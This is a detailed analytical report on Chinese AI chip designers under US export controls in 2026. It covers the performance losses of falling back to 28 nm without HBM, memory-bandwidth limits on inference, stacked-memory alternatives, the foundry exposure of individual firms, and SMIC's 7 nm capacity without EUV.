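A Chinese designer that doesn't want to wait for a licence can redesign its chip for TSMC's 28 nm process if it gives up HBM and advanced packaging. The new chip's transistors do less work for the same area and energy, and its memory delivers data more slowly. Training a large model is limited mostly by the older transistors, while generating answers with a trained model is limited mostly by the slower memory. These losses may matter little in a camera.

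Nvidia's A100 is a convenient example of a 7 nm AI accelerator because its specifications are public. Its TPP of 4,992 is slightly above the 3A090.a threshold, so a Chinese company couldn't have ordered an equivalent from TSMC without a licence.

### Transistors, power and clock speed

TSMC compares each process with an earlier one, so multiplying two of its comparisons gives a rough figure for the step from 28 nm to 7 nm. TSMC compares 7 nm with 16 nm on its website, and StatNano's *16FF+ (FinFET Plus)* (2016) reproduces TSMC's comparison of an improved 16 nm process with 28 nm.

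| | 16 nm against 28 nm | 7 nm against 16 nm | 7 nm against 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic density | about 2 times | 3 times | about 6 times |
| Speed at the same power | over 1.65 times | up to 1.3 times | about 2.1 times |
| Power at the same speed | 30% | 45% | about 14% |

A designer can run the same circuit faster or save energy, but can't get the full benefit of both. These figures come from TSMC, the seller, and they vary. In its 2018 annual report, TSMC put the power saving from 16 nm to 7 nm at 65 per cent. Estimates in *Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, roughly agree with TSMC's website, implying 2.9 times the density and a little under half the power.

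The gap in density is smaller for whole chips, because on-chip memory and external connections shrink less than logic. AMD's Fiji, a 28 nm graphics processor from 2015, had 8.9 billion transistors on 596 square millimetres, or about 15 million per square millimetre. The A100 has 66 million per square millimetre, 4.4 times as many. At Fiji's density, the largest die a foundry can print would hold about 13 billion transistors, a quarter of the A100's 54 billion.

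The designer then has to choose a clock speed. At the A100's clock speed, each operation would take about seven times as much energy, so a 28 nm die with a quarter of the A100's circuits would draw about 700 watts. The whole A100 draws 400. If the designer cut the clock speed by half or slightly more, the die would draw only about 100 watts but do about a ninth of the A100's work, at twice the energy per operation. (Both estimates treat all of the A100's power as if it went to logic, though some goes to memory.)

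### Google's 28 nm chip of 2015

A designer can do better than a shrunken A100 by building a simpler chip, as Google did with its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip. Google started the project in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search per person per day would double the computing its data centres had to do. It designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. The TPU only does inference, which means running models that other machines have already trained.

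Most of the TPU's work takes place in a grid of 256 by 256 units. In each clock cycle, every unit can multiply two 8-bit whole numbers and add the result to a running total. At 700 million cycles a second, the grid's 65,536 units can perform about 92 trillion operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately. The die covers at most 331 square millimetres and drew about 40 watts under load. It holds 28 mebibytes of memory, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, are stored in ordinary DDR3 memory on the circuit board.

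An A100 cut down to one 28 nm die would perform only about 70 trillion 8-bit operations a second, on more than twice the TPU's area. The TPU did better partly because an 8-bit whole-number multiplier can take up a sixth of the area of one for 16-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent both very large and very small values. Enlarged to the maximum die size, the TPU would have a TPP of about 1,900, above the practical limit of 1,600 for a Chinese designer's 7 nm data-centre chips. A designer that obeyed that limit could therefore move to 28 nm without losing peak computing power, if 8-bit whole numbers are good enough for its customers. The chip would still use more energy and lose HBM.

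However, the TPU rarely reached its peak speed. Its DDR3 memory delivered 34 gigabytes a second, so the chip had to perform about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps on every byte of weights to reach that peak. Jouppi and colleagues measured six applications that represented 95 per cent of the TPU's workload. Only the two image-type networks exceeded that threshold, at 1,750 and 2,888 steps per byte. Memory limited the other four, which performed between 64 and 200 steps per byte and made up about 90 per cent of the workload.

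One of the four was a network for handling sequences, with 64 steps per byte. Each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 34 billion bytes a second allowed at most 4.4 trillion operations a second. The network ran at 3.7 trillion. Across all six applications, weighted by use, the TPU averaged 21.4 trillion, less than a quarter of its peak. It was still about 15 times as fast at this work as one die of Nvidia's K80, a general-purpose 28 nm graphics card of the same period.

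Jouppi and colleagues also modelled an improved TPU on the same process. Raising the clock speed by half made almost no difference. Replacing the DDR3 with GDDR5, the graphics memory that the K80 used, raised bandwidth more than fivefold. The weighted average speed rose by a factor of 3.9, or 3.2 after including delays in the host computer. The change would have made the die about 10 per cent larger. GDDR5 sits on the circuit board and needs no advanced packaging, so a Chinese designer could make the same improvement today under TSMC's reported terms.

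Nvidia's H200 has about 22 times the TPU's peak rate at 8 bits, but 141 times its memory bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists eight stacks of HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin generation, at 2,048 gigabytes a second per stack. The total is about 16,400 gigabytes a second, or 480 times the TPU's bandwidth. The models have grown even faster. The largest of Google's six applications had 100 million weights, and a language model with 70 billion has 700 times as many.

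### Reading 70 gigabytes for every token

A language model has to finish each token, which is a word or part of a word, before it can start the next, and it uses practically all of its weights for each one. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits, or one byte, each takes up 70 gigabytes. That is too much to keep on the processor, so the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token. The time per token is therefore at least 70 gigabytes divided by the memory bandwidth.

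| Processor | Memory | Gigabytes a second | Time per token | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | HBM | 4,800 | 15 ms | 69 |
| H100 | HBM | 3,350 | 21 ms | 48 |
| A100 (80 GB version) | HBM | 2,039 | 34 ms | 29 |
| Nvidia L4 | Graphics memory | 300 | 233 ms | 4.3 |
| One K80 die, made at 28 nm | Graphics memory | 240 | 292 ms | 3.4 |
| First TPU, made at 28 nm | DDR3 | 34 | 2,059 ms | 0.5 |

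On an A100, the model generates text faster than most people read, while on a K80 die it would take about a minute to generate 150 words. This comparison understates the disadvantage of the chips without HBM, because the model wouldn't fit in the memory of a single L4, which has 24 gigabytes, or a single K80 die, which has 12.

Real chips don't reach these speeds, and fast ones can fall further short. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user. The L4 used 81 per cent of its peak bandwidth and the H100 only 27 per cent, so the H100 was less than four times as fast, even though its peak bandwidth is eleven times the L4's. A 70-billion-weight model has about nine times as much to read per token, so fixed delays would take up a smaller share of the time and the H100 would probably get closer to its peak.

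HBM is faster than standard memory mainly because it has more wires. According to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, a standard memory module on a circuit board has 64 data lines and a stack of HBM4 has 2,048, with each line running at about the same speed in both. A circuit board's wires are too wide and too far apart for that many lines, so HBM needs advanced packaging. TSMC's two conditions overlap because a designer that can't use advanced packaging can't use HBM either.

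Graphics memory falls between the two. It has a few hundred lines, each running at high speed. The newest kind gives Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card about 1,800 gigabytes a second, but that card's processor is made on a far more advanced node. The best 28 nm graphics cards with GDDR5 reached 384 gigabytes a second.

A 28 nm die can work with HBM. AMD's 28 nm Fiji chip used four stacks of first-generation HBM in 2015 and had a memory bandwidth of 512 gigabytes a second. A Chinese designer's difficulty therefore comes from TSMC's terms rather than the 28 nm process.

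Many newer models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the weights. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. At 8 bits per weight, reading those weights takes a little over half as long as reading the 70-billion-weight model, but storing the whole model takes almost ten times as much memory.

### Splitting the model over many chips

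Nine chips with the K80's graphics memory have a combined bandwidth of 2,160 gigabytes a second, slightly more than an A100. Each would store about 8 gigabytes of the 70-billion-weight model. If all nine read their shares at once, they would finish in 32 milliseconds. Splitting the model therefore solves the storage problem and, for a small group of chips, most of the bandwidth problem.

The chips also have to exchange partial results. Meta's Llama 2 70B, for example, has 80 layers, and the usual way of dividing each layer among the chips requires two exchanges per layer, or 160 per token. If each exchange takes 20 microseconds, the total is about 3 milliseconds, which is tolerable. On a slower network, at 100 microseconds per exchange, the total is 16 milliseconds, half as long as the reading itself.

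Adding chips doesn't reduce the number of exchanges. With 90 chips, the reading time would fall to about 3 milliseconds, but the 160 exchanges would take at least as long as before, so the group would be far less than ten times as fast. Ma and Patterson say the delay before a message arrives matters more here than the capacity of the connection, because the messages are small and frequent.

An operator could instead give each chip a set of complete layers. The chips then exchange far less data and can work on different users' tokens at the same time, but each token passes through them in turn, so it still takes 292 milliseconds.

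Serving users together helps in a similar way, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to every conversation. With 50 people using the model at once, a K80-type system would produce up to 170 tokens a second in total, but each person would still get only 3.4. The chip also has to read a separate record of each conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

None of these methods reduces the energy per operation, and every extra chip needs its own memory, board space and network connection. Ordinary memory is cheaper than HBM, however. Ma and Patterson calculate that HBM's cost per gigabyte rose by 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while the cost of standard DDR4 fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Prices of all kinds of memory surged in 2026.

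### Training, serving and small devices

Training reuses each weight across many examples, so computing power often matters more than memory bandwidth. In measurements reported in *Defying Moore*, an A100 training BERT, an early language model, spent 73 per cent of its time on operations limited by computing power and 17 per cent on operations limited by memory. On a chip with a ninth of the A100's computing power, the operations limited by computing power would alone take 6.6 times as long as the whole job takes on the A100, even with equally fast memory.

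A TPU-style design can't easily make up the difference, because training generally needs floating-point numbers and several times as much memory as inference. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.1 terabytes for a 70-billion-weight model. Holding that much would take more than 90 chips with 12 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results.

*Defying Moore* makes the best case for older nodes. Its model predicts that moving a large AI chip from 12 nm to 7 nm speeds up typical workloads by only 1.6 to 2 times, because better transistors don't make memory faster. The paper also presents a simulated 12 nm design that outperforms the A100 and H100 through specialisation. But the model assumes that the older chip has the same memory bandwidth as the newer one, and the simulated design preferably uses HBM, which TSMC's terms rule out. The 16 nm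 limit also rules out 12 nm, and 28 nm has about half the density of 12 nm.

When a chip runs a model for users, it first processes the prompt, and it can handle all of the prompt's tokens together. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For Qwen3, a Chinese model, *FengHuang* (2025) found that writing the answer requires about 100 times as much data per operation as processing the prompt.

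A 28 nm chip is slow at both reading a prompt and writing the answer. A 70-billion-weight model needs about 1,400 trillion operations to read a 10,000-token prompt, or two per weight for each token. At peak speed, an A100 would take just over 2 seconds and the first TPU 15 seconds. If the model then wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the A100 would need about 3 minutes, and a system limited to one K80 die's bandwidth would need about 24 minutes. Models that reason at length have become common, and according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), they make memory bandwidth even more important.

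Small models need much less memory bandwidth. One of the image networks that Google ran on the TPU had 8 million weights, which take up 8 megabytes at 8 bits each. A camera that runs such a network on 30 frames a second has to read at most 240 megabytes of weights a second, which the cheapest memory can supply. The TPU ran that network at 86 trillion operations a second, close to its peak.

Chinese companies have sold 28 nm chips of this kind for years. Horizon Robotics' Journey 2, made by TSMC, performs about 4 trillion operations a second on roughly 2 watts, enough to recognise lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. Newer driver-assistance systems run larger models that need hundreds of trillions of operations a second. A 28 nm chip could approach that only with a very large die, and few carmakers would accept the power it would draw and the heat it would produce.

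Such a chip could even run a small language model. A model with 7 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 3.5 gigabytes. A single memory module of the type used in phones and laptops supplies about 51 gigabytes a second, enough to generate up to 14 tokens a second. That would be fast enough for a voice assistant in a car but too slow for writing long reports.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

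A designer could avoid external memory by storing the weights in SRAM, a type of memory built into the processor itself. A chip can read its own SRAM extremely quickly, and the method needs no advanced packaging, so TSMC's terms don't exclude it. But SRAM takes up a lot of space. In the TPU, 24 mebibytes took up almost a third of the die. At that density, the largest 28 nm die would hold roughly 200 megabytes if it contained nothing else, and a 70-billion-weight model would need about 350 such dies.

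Two American companies, Cerebras and Groq, built processors around this idea, and Cerebras made each one from a whole wafer to get more SRAM. Ma and Patterson call designs with only SRAM "insufficient" for language models and say that both companies later had to add external memory. The method remains useful for small models, such as an 8-megabyte image network, which would easily fit on a 28 nm die.

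Another option is to put small processors inside the memory chips. SK Hynix has done this with graphics memory, which doesn't need advanced packaging. But each processor can reach only its own part of the memory. According to Ma and Patterson, software would have to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. A 70-gigabyte model would need at least 1,100 such pieces.

### Stacking memory on older logic

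Chinese engineers have put more effort into stacking ordinary memory chips directly on a processor. Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association and the best-known advocate of this approach, argues that 14 nm logic combined with 18 nm memory could approach the performance of Nvidia's 4 nm AI processors, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by TrendForce (2025).

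The proposal relies on hybrid bonding, in which a factory polishes two wafers or dies until they are almost perfectly flat and joins their copper contacts without solder. The contacts can then be much closer together than in ordinary packaging. Data can pass through the whole surface of the chip instead of only along the processor's edges, as with HBM. It also travels a much shorter distance, which saves energy.

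In July 2026 the Chinese company DFSX presented the DF1000, a 14 nm processor with stacked memory. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports the company's figures of 520 trillion 16-bit operations a second and a memory bandwidth of up to 6.4 terabytes a second. When Wei made the proposal, Tom's Hardware called it hypothetical and saw no evidence that such a processor existed, but that objection is now out of date.

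If those figures are right, the DF1000 has more computing power than the A100 and more memory bandwidth than the H200. It could read 70 gigabytes in 11 milliseconds. The computing figure is about four times that of Nvidia's V100, which filled an 815-square-millimetre die on a similar node, so DFSX has probably combined several dies. Peak figures are a poor guide to how many working processors DFSX can make, or how well they run real models.

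Capacity is also limited because the memory has to fit above the processor. By common industry estimates, 18 nm memory stores 0.15 to 0.2 gigabits per square millimetre. One layer over an 800-square-millimetre processor would therefore hold 15 to 20 gigabytes, and a 70-gigabyte model would need at least four layers or several processors. In August 2026 a Chinese company, Qianhe Yibang, announced that it had powered on a chip with four layers of stacked memory, according to Leiphone's *谦合益邦打造全球首款4层3D DRAM存算一体芯片*.

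Small devices may be an easier market because their models need less memory. Shanghai's Guangyu Xinchen said it had moved its stacked processors for such devices from testing to mass production, DIGITIMES reported in August (Hsiao, 2026). In Taiwan, PieceMakers plans to ship stacked memory for similar products in 2027 (Downing, 2026, *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*).

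A stack is harder to cool because it has less surface for its volume, and hot memory loses its stored charge faster. Older logic adds to the heat because it uses more energy per operation. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a low clock speed and voltage, since generating tokens takes little computation. For one user, a model stored at 8 bits needs two operations per byte, so a bandwidth of 6.4 terabytes a second requires only about 13 trillion operations a second. The first TPU, built at 28 nm, could do seven times that.

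A 28 nm processor with stacked memory could therefore generate answers quickly, although it would still be slow at training and long prompts. But the hybrid bonding that attaches the memory is a form of advanced packaging, and TSMC's reported condition covers any chip that requires it. Having the memory attached in China would also break the condition, and TSMC now asks who packages its customers' chips. Wei's proposal avoids TSMC by using Chinese factories for the logic, the memory and the bonding.

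## The Chinese designers that relied on TSMC and Samsung

The best-known Chinese AI chip designers had little TSMC business left to lose by November 2026, because the US government had already put them on the Entity List. The attestation route overcame only the presumption, so a foundry still needed a licence to supply a listed company. The suspensions threatened smaller designers and the chip units of internet companies, which were not on the list.

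Miao Tianyi of the investment firm Puzhuo Capital sorts the designers in much the same way in *最高跌超85%，国产GPU为何集体下跌？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志. Miao groups Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads with Huawei as companies on the Entity List that now rely mostly on Chinese factories. Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame aren't on the list, and had kept TSMC and other foreign foundries in reserve for their next high-end chips. MetaX committed early to a Chinese 12 nm production line. Miao is an outside investor and may be wrong about which foundry makes which chip, but the Entity List dates are public.

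The table shows each designer's best-documented AI chip or project, which isn't always its newest.

| Designer | AI chip | Known manufacturer and node | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Hanguang 800 (2019) | TSMC, 12 nm | No known listing |
| Baidu | First Kunlun (2020) | Samsung, 14 nm | No known listing |
| ByteDance | In-house project | TSMC at 5 nm (planned in 2024), later Samsung | No known listing |
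| Tencent | Zixiao (2021) | Undisclosed | No known listing |
| Hygon | Shensuan | Undisclosed, 7 nm | 2019 |
| Cambricon | Siyuan 370 (2021) | TSMC, 7 nm | 2022 |
| Biren | BR100 (2022) | TSMC, 7 nm | 2023 |
| Moore Threads | MTT S5000 | Undisclosed | 2023 |
| MetaX | C500 | TSMC, 7 nm | No known listing |
| Enflame | First data-centre chip (2019) | GlobalFoundries, 12 nm | No known listing |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Tiangai 100 (2021) | TSMC, 7 nm | No known listing |

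The gaps are mostly deliberate. Chinese prospectuses often identify a foundry only by a label such as "Supplier A", and a designer that names its foreign manufacturer invites questions from the US government.

### Cambricon after TSMC

Cambricon lost access to TSMC almost four years before the November 2026 rule. Its Siyuan 370 processor combines two 7 nm dies with 39 billion transistors in total. In December 2022 BIS put the company on the Entity List and extended the restriction to chips made abroad with US technology, so TSMC could no longer supply it without a licence. Cambricon has since warned investors in its annual reports that the listing threatens the stability of its supply chain.

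The company doesn't say who makes its newer Siyuan 590, though industry reports point to SMIC. The company's revenue stayed at about 700 million yuan in both 2022 and 2023. In the first half of 2025 it reached about 2.9 billion yuan, more than 40 times the figure for the same period of 2024. Some of that growth came because US limits on Nvidia's sales in China left Chinese customers looking for other suppliers. Still, the recovery suggests that a designer can prosper after losing TSMC if it survives a couple of lean years and gets capacity at a Chinese foundry.

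A designer that moves now may find advanced capacity in China harder to get. An unnamed fund manager told 财经杂志 that China's advanced production lines serve the leading designers first, which is why some second-tier companies went abroad. The manager expects those companies to face delayed trial runs and uncertain revenue in 2027.

### How Biren slowed its chip and still lost TSMC

Biren, a Shanghai company, presented the BR100 in August 2022. The processor had 77 billion transistors on two 7 nm dies, and Biren gave its speed as 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is a TPP of about 16,400, slightly more than the H200's.

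Two months later BIS introduced its first AI chip controls, which set a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for a chip's connections. Bloomberg reported that month that TSMC had suspended work for Biren while it checked whether the company's products fell under the rule. In November 2022 the Financial Times reported that Biren and Alibaba were changing their most advanced designs to stay within the limits. The transfer rate Biren listed for the BR100 on its website had fallen from 640 to 576 gigabytes a second.

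This was a cut of only a tenth, and it left the chip's peak computing power above the limit that applied to faster-connected chips. It kept the chip outside the controls for less than a year, because the thresholds of October 2023 did not depend on connection speed. To get under a TPP of 4,800, Biren would have had to cut the BR100's computing power by over 70 per cent. BIS put Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List at the same time, so even a much weaker chip would have needed a licence.

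Biren's later prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale describes a smaller processor, the BR106, and the BR166, which joins two BR106 dies. On November 25, 2026, after rumours about its suppliers, the company told the 21st Century Business Herald that it had bought nothing subject to US export rules since the 2023 listing. It said it had replaced earlier purchases with Chinese products or its own work, and now bought chip manufacturing and packaging in China, according to *壁仞科技：目前从国内供应商采购芯片制造及封装服务* (2026), a report of the statement on the financial site Eastmoney.

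Biren's claim about its manufacturer is plausible, since the listing left it few alternatives. Its claim to have bought nothing subject to US rules is harder to accept. For companies listed this way, the foreign direct product rule can also cover chips that a Chinese factory makes with American machines, and SMIC's factories contain many such machines. Biren may read the rule differently or use a manufacturer that avoids those machines, but it hasn't said which.

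### The designs MetaX and Enflame weakened

MetaX and Enflame, also from Shanghai, were not on the Entity List, so they could keep using TSMC if they made weaker chips. Reuters reported in June 2024 that both had sent TSMC downgraded designs in late 2023, after BIS tightened the thresholds. MetaX had run out of its C500 processor by early 2024 and offered a weaker one, the C280.

At 7 nm, the performance-density test tightly constrained these designers. A designer could stay under the threshold by spreading the same circuits over a larger die, which would cost more per chip, or by removing or disabling arithmetic units. Either way, it would be selling a worse product than its engineers could design, while competing with Huawei, whose Ascend processors had no such limit once Huawei had the dies.

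The Commerce Department halted even these orders with a letter in November 2024. The attestation route reopened TSMC to smaller chips in early 2025, but by then MetaX was developing the C600, which it says relies on a Chinese supply chain. Miao's view that MetaX depends little on foreign foundries fits this history. It is less clear which factory made the chips MetaX sells today, because a designer can keep selling stock from an earlier foundry for a year or more.

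Enflame seems more exposed. GlobalFoundries, an American company, made its first chip, so Enflame has changed foundries before. Its prospectus also shows that it depends heavily on Tencent, which owned about a fifth of the company and accounted for more than 70 per cent of its sales in the first nine months of 2025. Any delay at Enflame would therefore also affect Tencent's data centres, even if Tencent itself had ordered nothing from TSMC or Samsung.

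### Baidu and ByteDance at Samsung

Baidu is the clearest case of a company still using a foreign foundry in 2026. Its chip unit, Kunlun, has worked with Samsung since 2019, when the two companies announced that Samsung would make the first Kunlun processor at 14 nm and package it with HBM. Baidu said the chip could perform 260 trillion operations a second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 2,080. The Financial Times still named Kunlun as a Samsung customer in its report on the suspension.

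박's account of that report doesn't identify the halted chips. Baidu said in 2025 that it would introduce a new inference processor, the M100, in early 2026 and a more powerful one, the M300, in 2027. The suspension could delay Baidu's plans if Samsung makes either chip, but neither company has confirmed that Samsung does.

The Financial Times also named ByteDance, which seems to have moved to Samsung from TSMC. In 2024 Reuters reported that ByteDance was developing a 5 nm AI processor with the American company Broadcom and that TSMC would manufacture it. *Further Chip Restrictions on China*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI about the halt that November, also describes ByteDance as a TSMC partner. In February 2026 sources told Reuters that ByteDance was negotiating with Samsung to make an AI chip, but ByteDance said this was inaccurate. A move to Samsung would be expected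 after the 2024 letter, which applied only to TSMC. However, the presumption had applied to Samsung too since January 2025.

Chinese customers paid more for this access in the months before they lost it. Samsung raised its prices for advanced chip manufacturing by 10 to 15 per cent from July 2026, according to *Samsung взвинтила цены на чипы под заказ. Больше всего пострадали китайцы* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews. It says Chinese customers were the worst affected because they had no alternative. This suggests they were still ordering at Samsung's advanced nodes that summer, though it doesn't show how much they ordered or whether the chips were for AI.

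Alibaba appears to have left TSMC earlier. *Further Chip Restrictions on China* lists it with Baidu and Tencent among the companies that had depended on TSMC in 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a Chinese company was making Alibaba's newer AI processor, whereas TSMC had made an earlier one. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Alibaba is expanding its use of its own chips and that Tencent expects a delay to its Hunyuan AI model. Radar Digital is a weak, second-hand source, and a shortage of any processor, including Nvidia's, could delay Hunyuan.

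### What could have passed the transistor count

Even unlisted designers could use the attestation route only for chips within its limit of 30 billion transistors. The BR100 has more than twice that number, and Cambricon's Siyuan 370 also exceeds the limit.

Iluvatar's Tiangai 100, which TSMC made at 7 nm, is closer to what the route allowed. It has 24 billion transistors, a count that a foundry could have certified. But Iluvatar gives its speed as 147 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 2,350. A chip with that TPP stays under the density limit of 5.92 only if its logic covers more than 397 square millimetres. At the A100's average density, 24 billion transistors would cover about 364 square millimetres. The Tiangai 100 would therefore probably have fallen under 3A090.a and needed a licence, despite meeting the transistor limit.

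Alibaba's Hanguang 800, designed in 2019, has only 17 billion transistors, on a 12 nm die of 709 square millimetres. It was built for inference and performs up to 825 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 6,600. It could therefore pass the transistor-count test and still exceed the first 3A090.a threshold. TPP is only a rough measure of a chip's usefulness, however. The A100 has a lower TPP than the Hanguang 800 but is much more useful for training, because the Hanguang 800 is a specialised processor.

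A designer would have had to weaken either chip to order it legally from TSMC without a licence. The unnamed companies with access to TSMC's 7 nm process before November 19 may have done so. If they did, they have lost a source of inference chips that were suited to ordinary workloads and far weaker than Nvidia's best.

### What the companies have said since November 19

Iluvatar and Enflame responded on November 20, a day after the rule took effect. Iluvatar wrote on its WeChat account that production and business were normal and that it worked closely with several Chinese suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Enflame said it had a healthy order backlog and was working with Chinese partners to develop data-centre chips using a domestic supply chain.

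In the statements Yicai Global reports, neither company tells investors where its current chips come from. Enflame's wording suggests that at least some of its domestically made products are still in development. Both companies could truthfully call production normal while selling finished stock, since a halt in wafer supplies would take months to affect sales. Miao also expects no immediate effect on existing orders and sees the risk in the next generation of chips.

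Iluvatar and Enflame would also have to pay for a redesign out of shrinking margins. 魏 (2026) reports in *流片不确定性升温，国产GPU四小龙股价集体重挫* that Iluvatar's gross margin in the first half of 2026 was 64.5 per cent on training GPUs but only 35.6 per cent on inference GPUs. Enflame's third-generation inference cards earned 34.5 per cent in 2025. Demand in China is shifting towards inference, which is less profitable for Iluvatar.

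Investors remained worried, and Enflame's shares fell 20 per cent on November 19 and MetaX's almost 15 per cent, according to the Economic Observer's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026). On November 25 Biren lost nearly 25 per cent and Iluvatar 18.5 per cent. These falls do not reliably show which companies used TSMC or Samsung. Biren fell furthest that day although it had been on the Entity List for three years, and Miao attributes its fall partly to its valuation and shareholder structure. Makers of chip-design software and testing equipment also fell sharply. A brokerage analyst told 财经杂志 that the market was pricing in the worst case and that evidence from the industry pointed to a less serious problem.

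Part of the alarm came from a rumour on the evening of November 18 that Samsung had begun strict checks on who was behind its Chinese orders. Foundry and design companies told Shanghai Securities News that the rumour was inaccurate and that Samsung had issued no such instructions (*国产算力板块暴跌*, 2026). The Financial Times reported Samsung's suspension the same day. Both accounts can be right, because Samsung could stop shipments to comply with the rule without introducing new checks of its own.

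One person close to the foundries told Shanghai Securities News that BIS would very probably approve Samsung's Chinese orders at 14 nm and 7 nm. The person cited the outcome of TSMC's earlier customer reviews and China's own ability to make such chips. Approval of orders at 5 nm and below might depend on the chip's size and purpose. The argument has some commercial logic, since a refusal achieves less if the customer can get the same chip at home. But China's advanced capacity is scarce, and BIS normally applies a presumption of denial to chips under 3A090.a. If the forecast is right, Kunlun's older designs have better prospects than a 5 nm chip for ByteDance.

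According to the Economic Observer, a designer might also keep its orders by asking BIS in advance to classify a chip. If BIS decides that the chip isn't controlled, the foundry can keep making it. New chips without a classification have to wait for a licence or move to a Chinese factory. This route is plausible because BIS has long classified goods on request, and it would favour designers that had applied before November. No AI chip designer is publicly known to have kept an order this way.

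### How many designers still depended on foreign foundries

The claim that many Chinese AI chip designers still used TSMC or Samsung rests on few named cases. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reports that "several" did but names none. The Straits Times cites one unnamed source for its report that "some" designers used TSMC's 7 nm process. The Financial Times named Baidu and ByteDance as Samsung's customers, and Miao named Iluvatar and Enflame as companies with foreign capacity in reserve. No public evidence identifies an AI chip designer whose order TSMC halted in November 2026.

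Using a foreign foundry is also different from using the attestation route. 박 reports that some Chinese companies used the route, but many of them probably designed chips other than AI processors, for phones, cars or, as the Economic Observer adds, high-speed optical networks. These chips could stay under the transistor limit more easily than a large AI processor.

Shipment figures indicate the scale of the AI designers' exposure. The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to 魏, of which Nvidia supplied 34 per cent, or about 680,000. GPUs made up 991,000 of the total. If all of Nvidia's chips were GPUs, every other GPU supplier together shipped about 310,000, or 15 per cent of the market. Iluvatar's share must be smaller still, because that group also includes Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren, which mostly rely on Chinese factories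 if Miao is right.

The other 1.016 million were non-GPU accelerators, a category that grew by almost 80 per cent and overtook GPUs for the first time. Its main suppliers include Huawei and Cambricon, which lost access to TSMC years ago. The category also includes Baidu's Kunlun chips, which could be the largest group of Chinese AI processors still made by a foreign foundry in 2026, but neither Baidu nor Samsung has published how many Samsung made.

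## SMIC as the replacement manufacturer

A Chinese AI chip designer that can't get a US licence for TSMC or Samsung will usually turn to SMIC. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, calls it China's only 7 nm-class foundry. SMIC makes working AI processors and produces more of them each year. But its factories were running at nearly full capacity before the November 2026 rule, and Huawei gets wafers before almost any other customer.

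### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

The most advanced foundries print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export restrictions bar it from selling them to China. SMIC relies on ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm.

The wavelength and the lens together limit how fine a pattern a machine can print:

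width of the narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and is 1.35 in the best deep-ultraviolet machines. The factor k depends on the factory's methods and is hard to get below about 0.28. The narrowest line is therefore about 40 nm wide, with a gap of the same width beside it, so the pattern repeats about every 80 nm. In a typical 7 nm process, the finest patterns repeat every 30 to 40 nm.

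A factory can close that gap by patterning the same layer more than once. It can split the layer's lines between two masks, then print and etch the second set between the lines of the first. It can also print a row of ridges, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the ridges. This leaves two thin walls in place of each ridge, doubling the number of lines in the same space. Repeating the procedure doubles the number again.

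TSMC made its own first 7 nm chips this way, including Nvidia's A100, so the method can produce good processors. But each extra step can ruin more dies. Ten extra steps that each ruined 2 per cent of the dies would together ruin about 18 per cent. The second pattern also has to line up with the first. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, ASML can't sell China machines that align patterns to within less than 1.5 nm, although its best machines align them to within less than 1 nm. China's own lithography machines are suitable only for 28 nm and older processes.

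Repeated patterning also sends each wafer through the lithography machines more often, so a factory with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers, and each one costs more. TSMC could respond by buying more machines or by switching to EUV, as it did for its later processes, but SMIC can't buy EUV machines.

SMIC has still made progress. The research institute Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is about a quarter more than common estimates for TSMC's original 7 nm process, but half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin processors. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on N+3 found similar progress in density but a significant gap in energy efficiency.

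Reports of 5 nm production at SMIC are harder to confirm. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a forum copy of a Korean press report, forecasts a yield (the share of dies that work) of about 30 per cent and a price about 50 per cent above TSMC's. The "5 nm" process may have been N+3, since foundries choose their own node names. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be about 20 per cent denser than N+3, which would bring it close to common estimates for TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020. Huawei will probably use N+4 for an AI processor due in late 2028.

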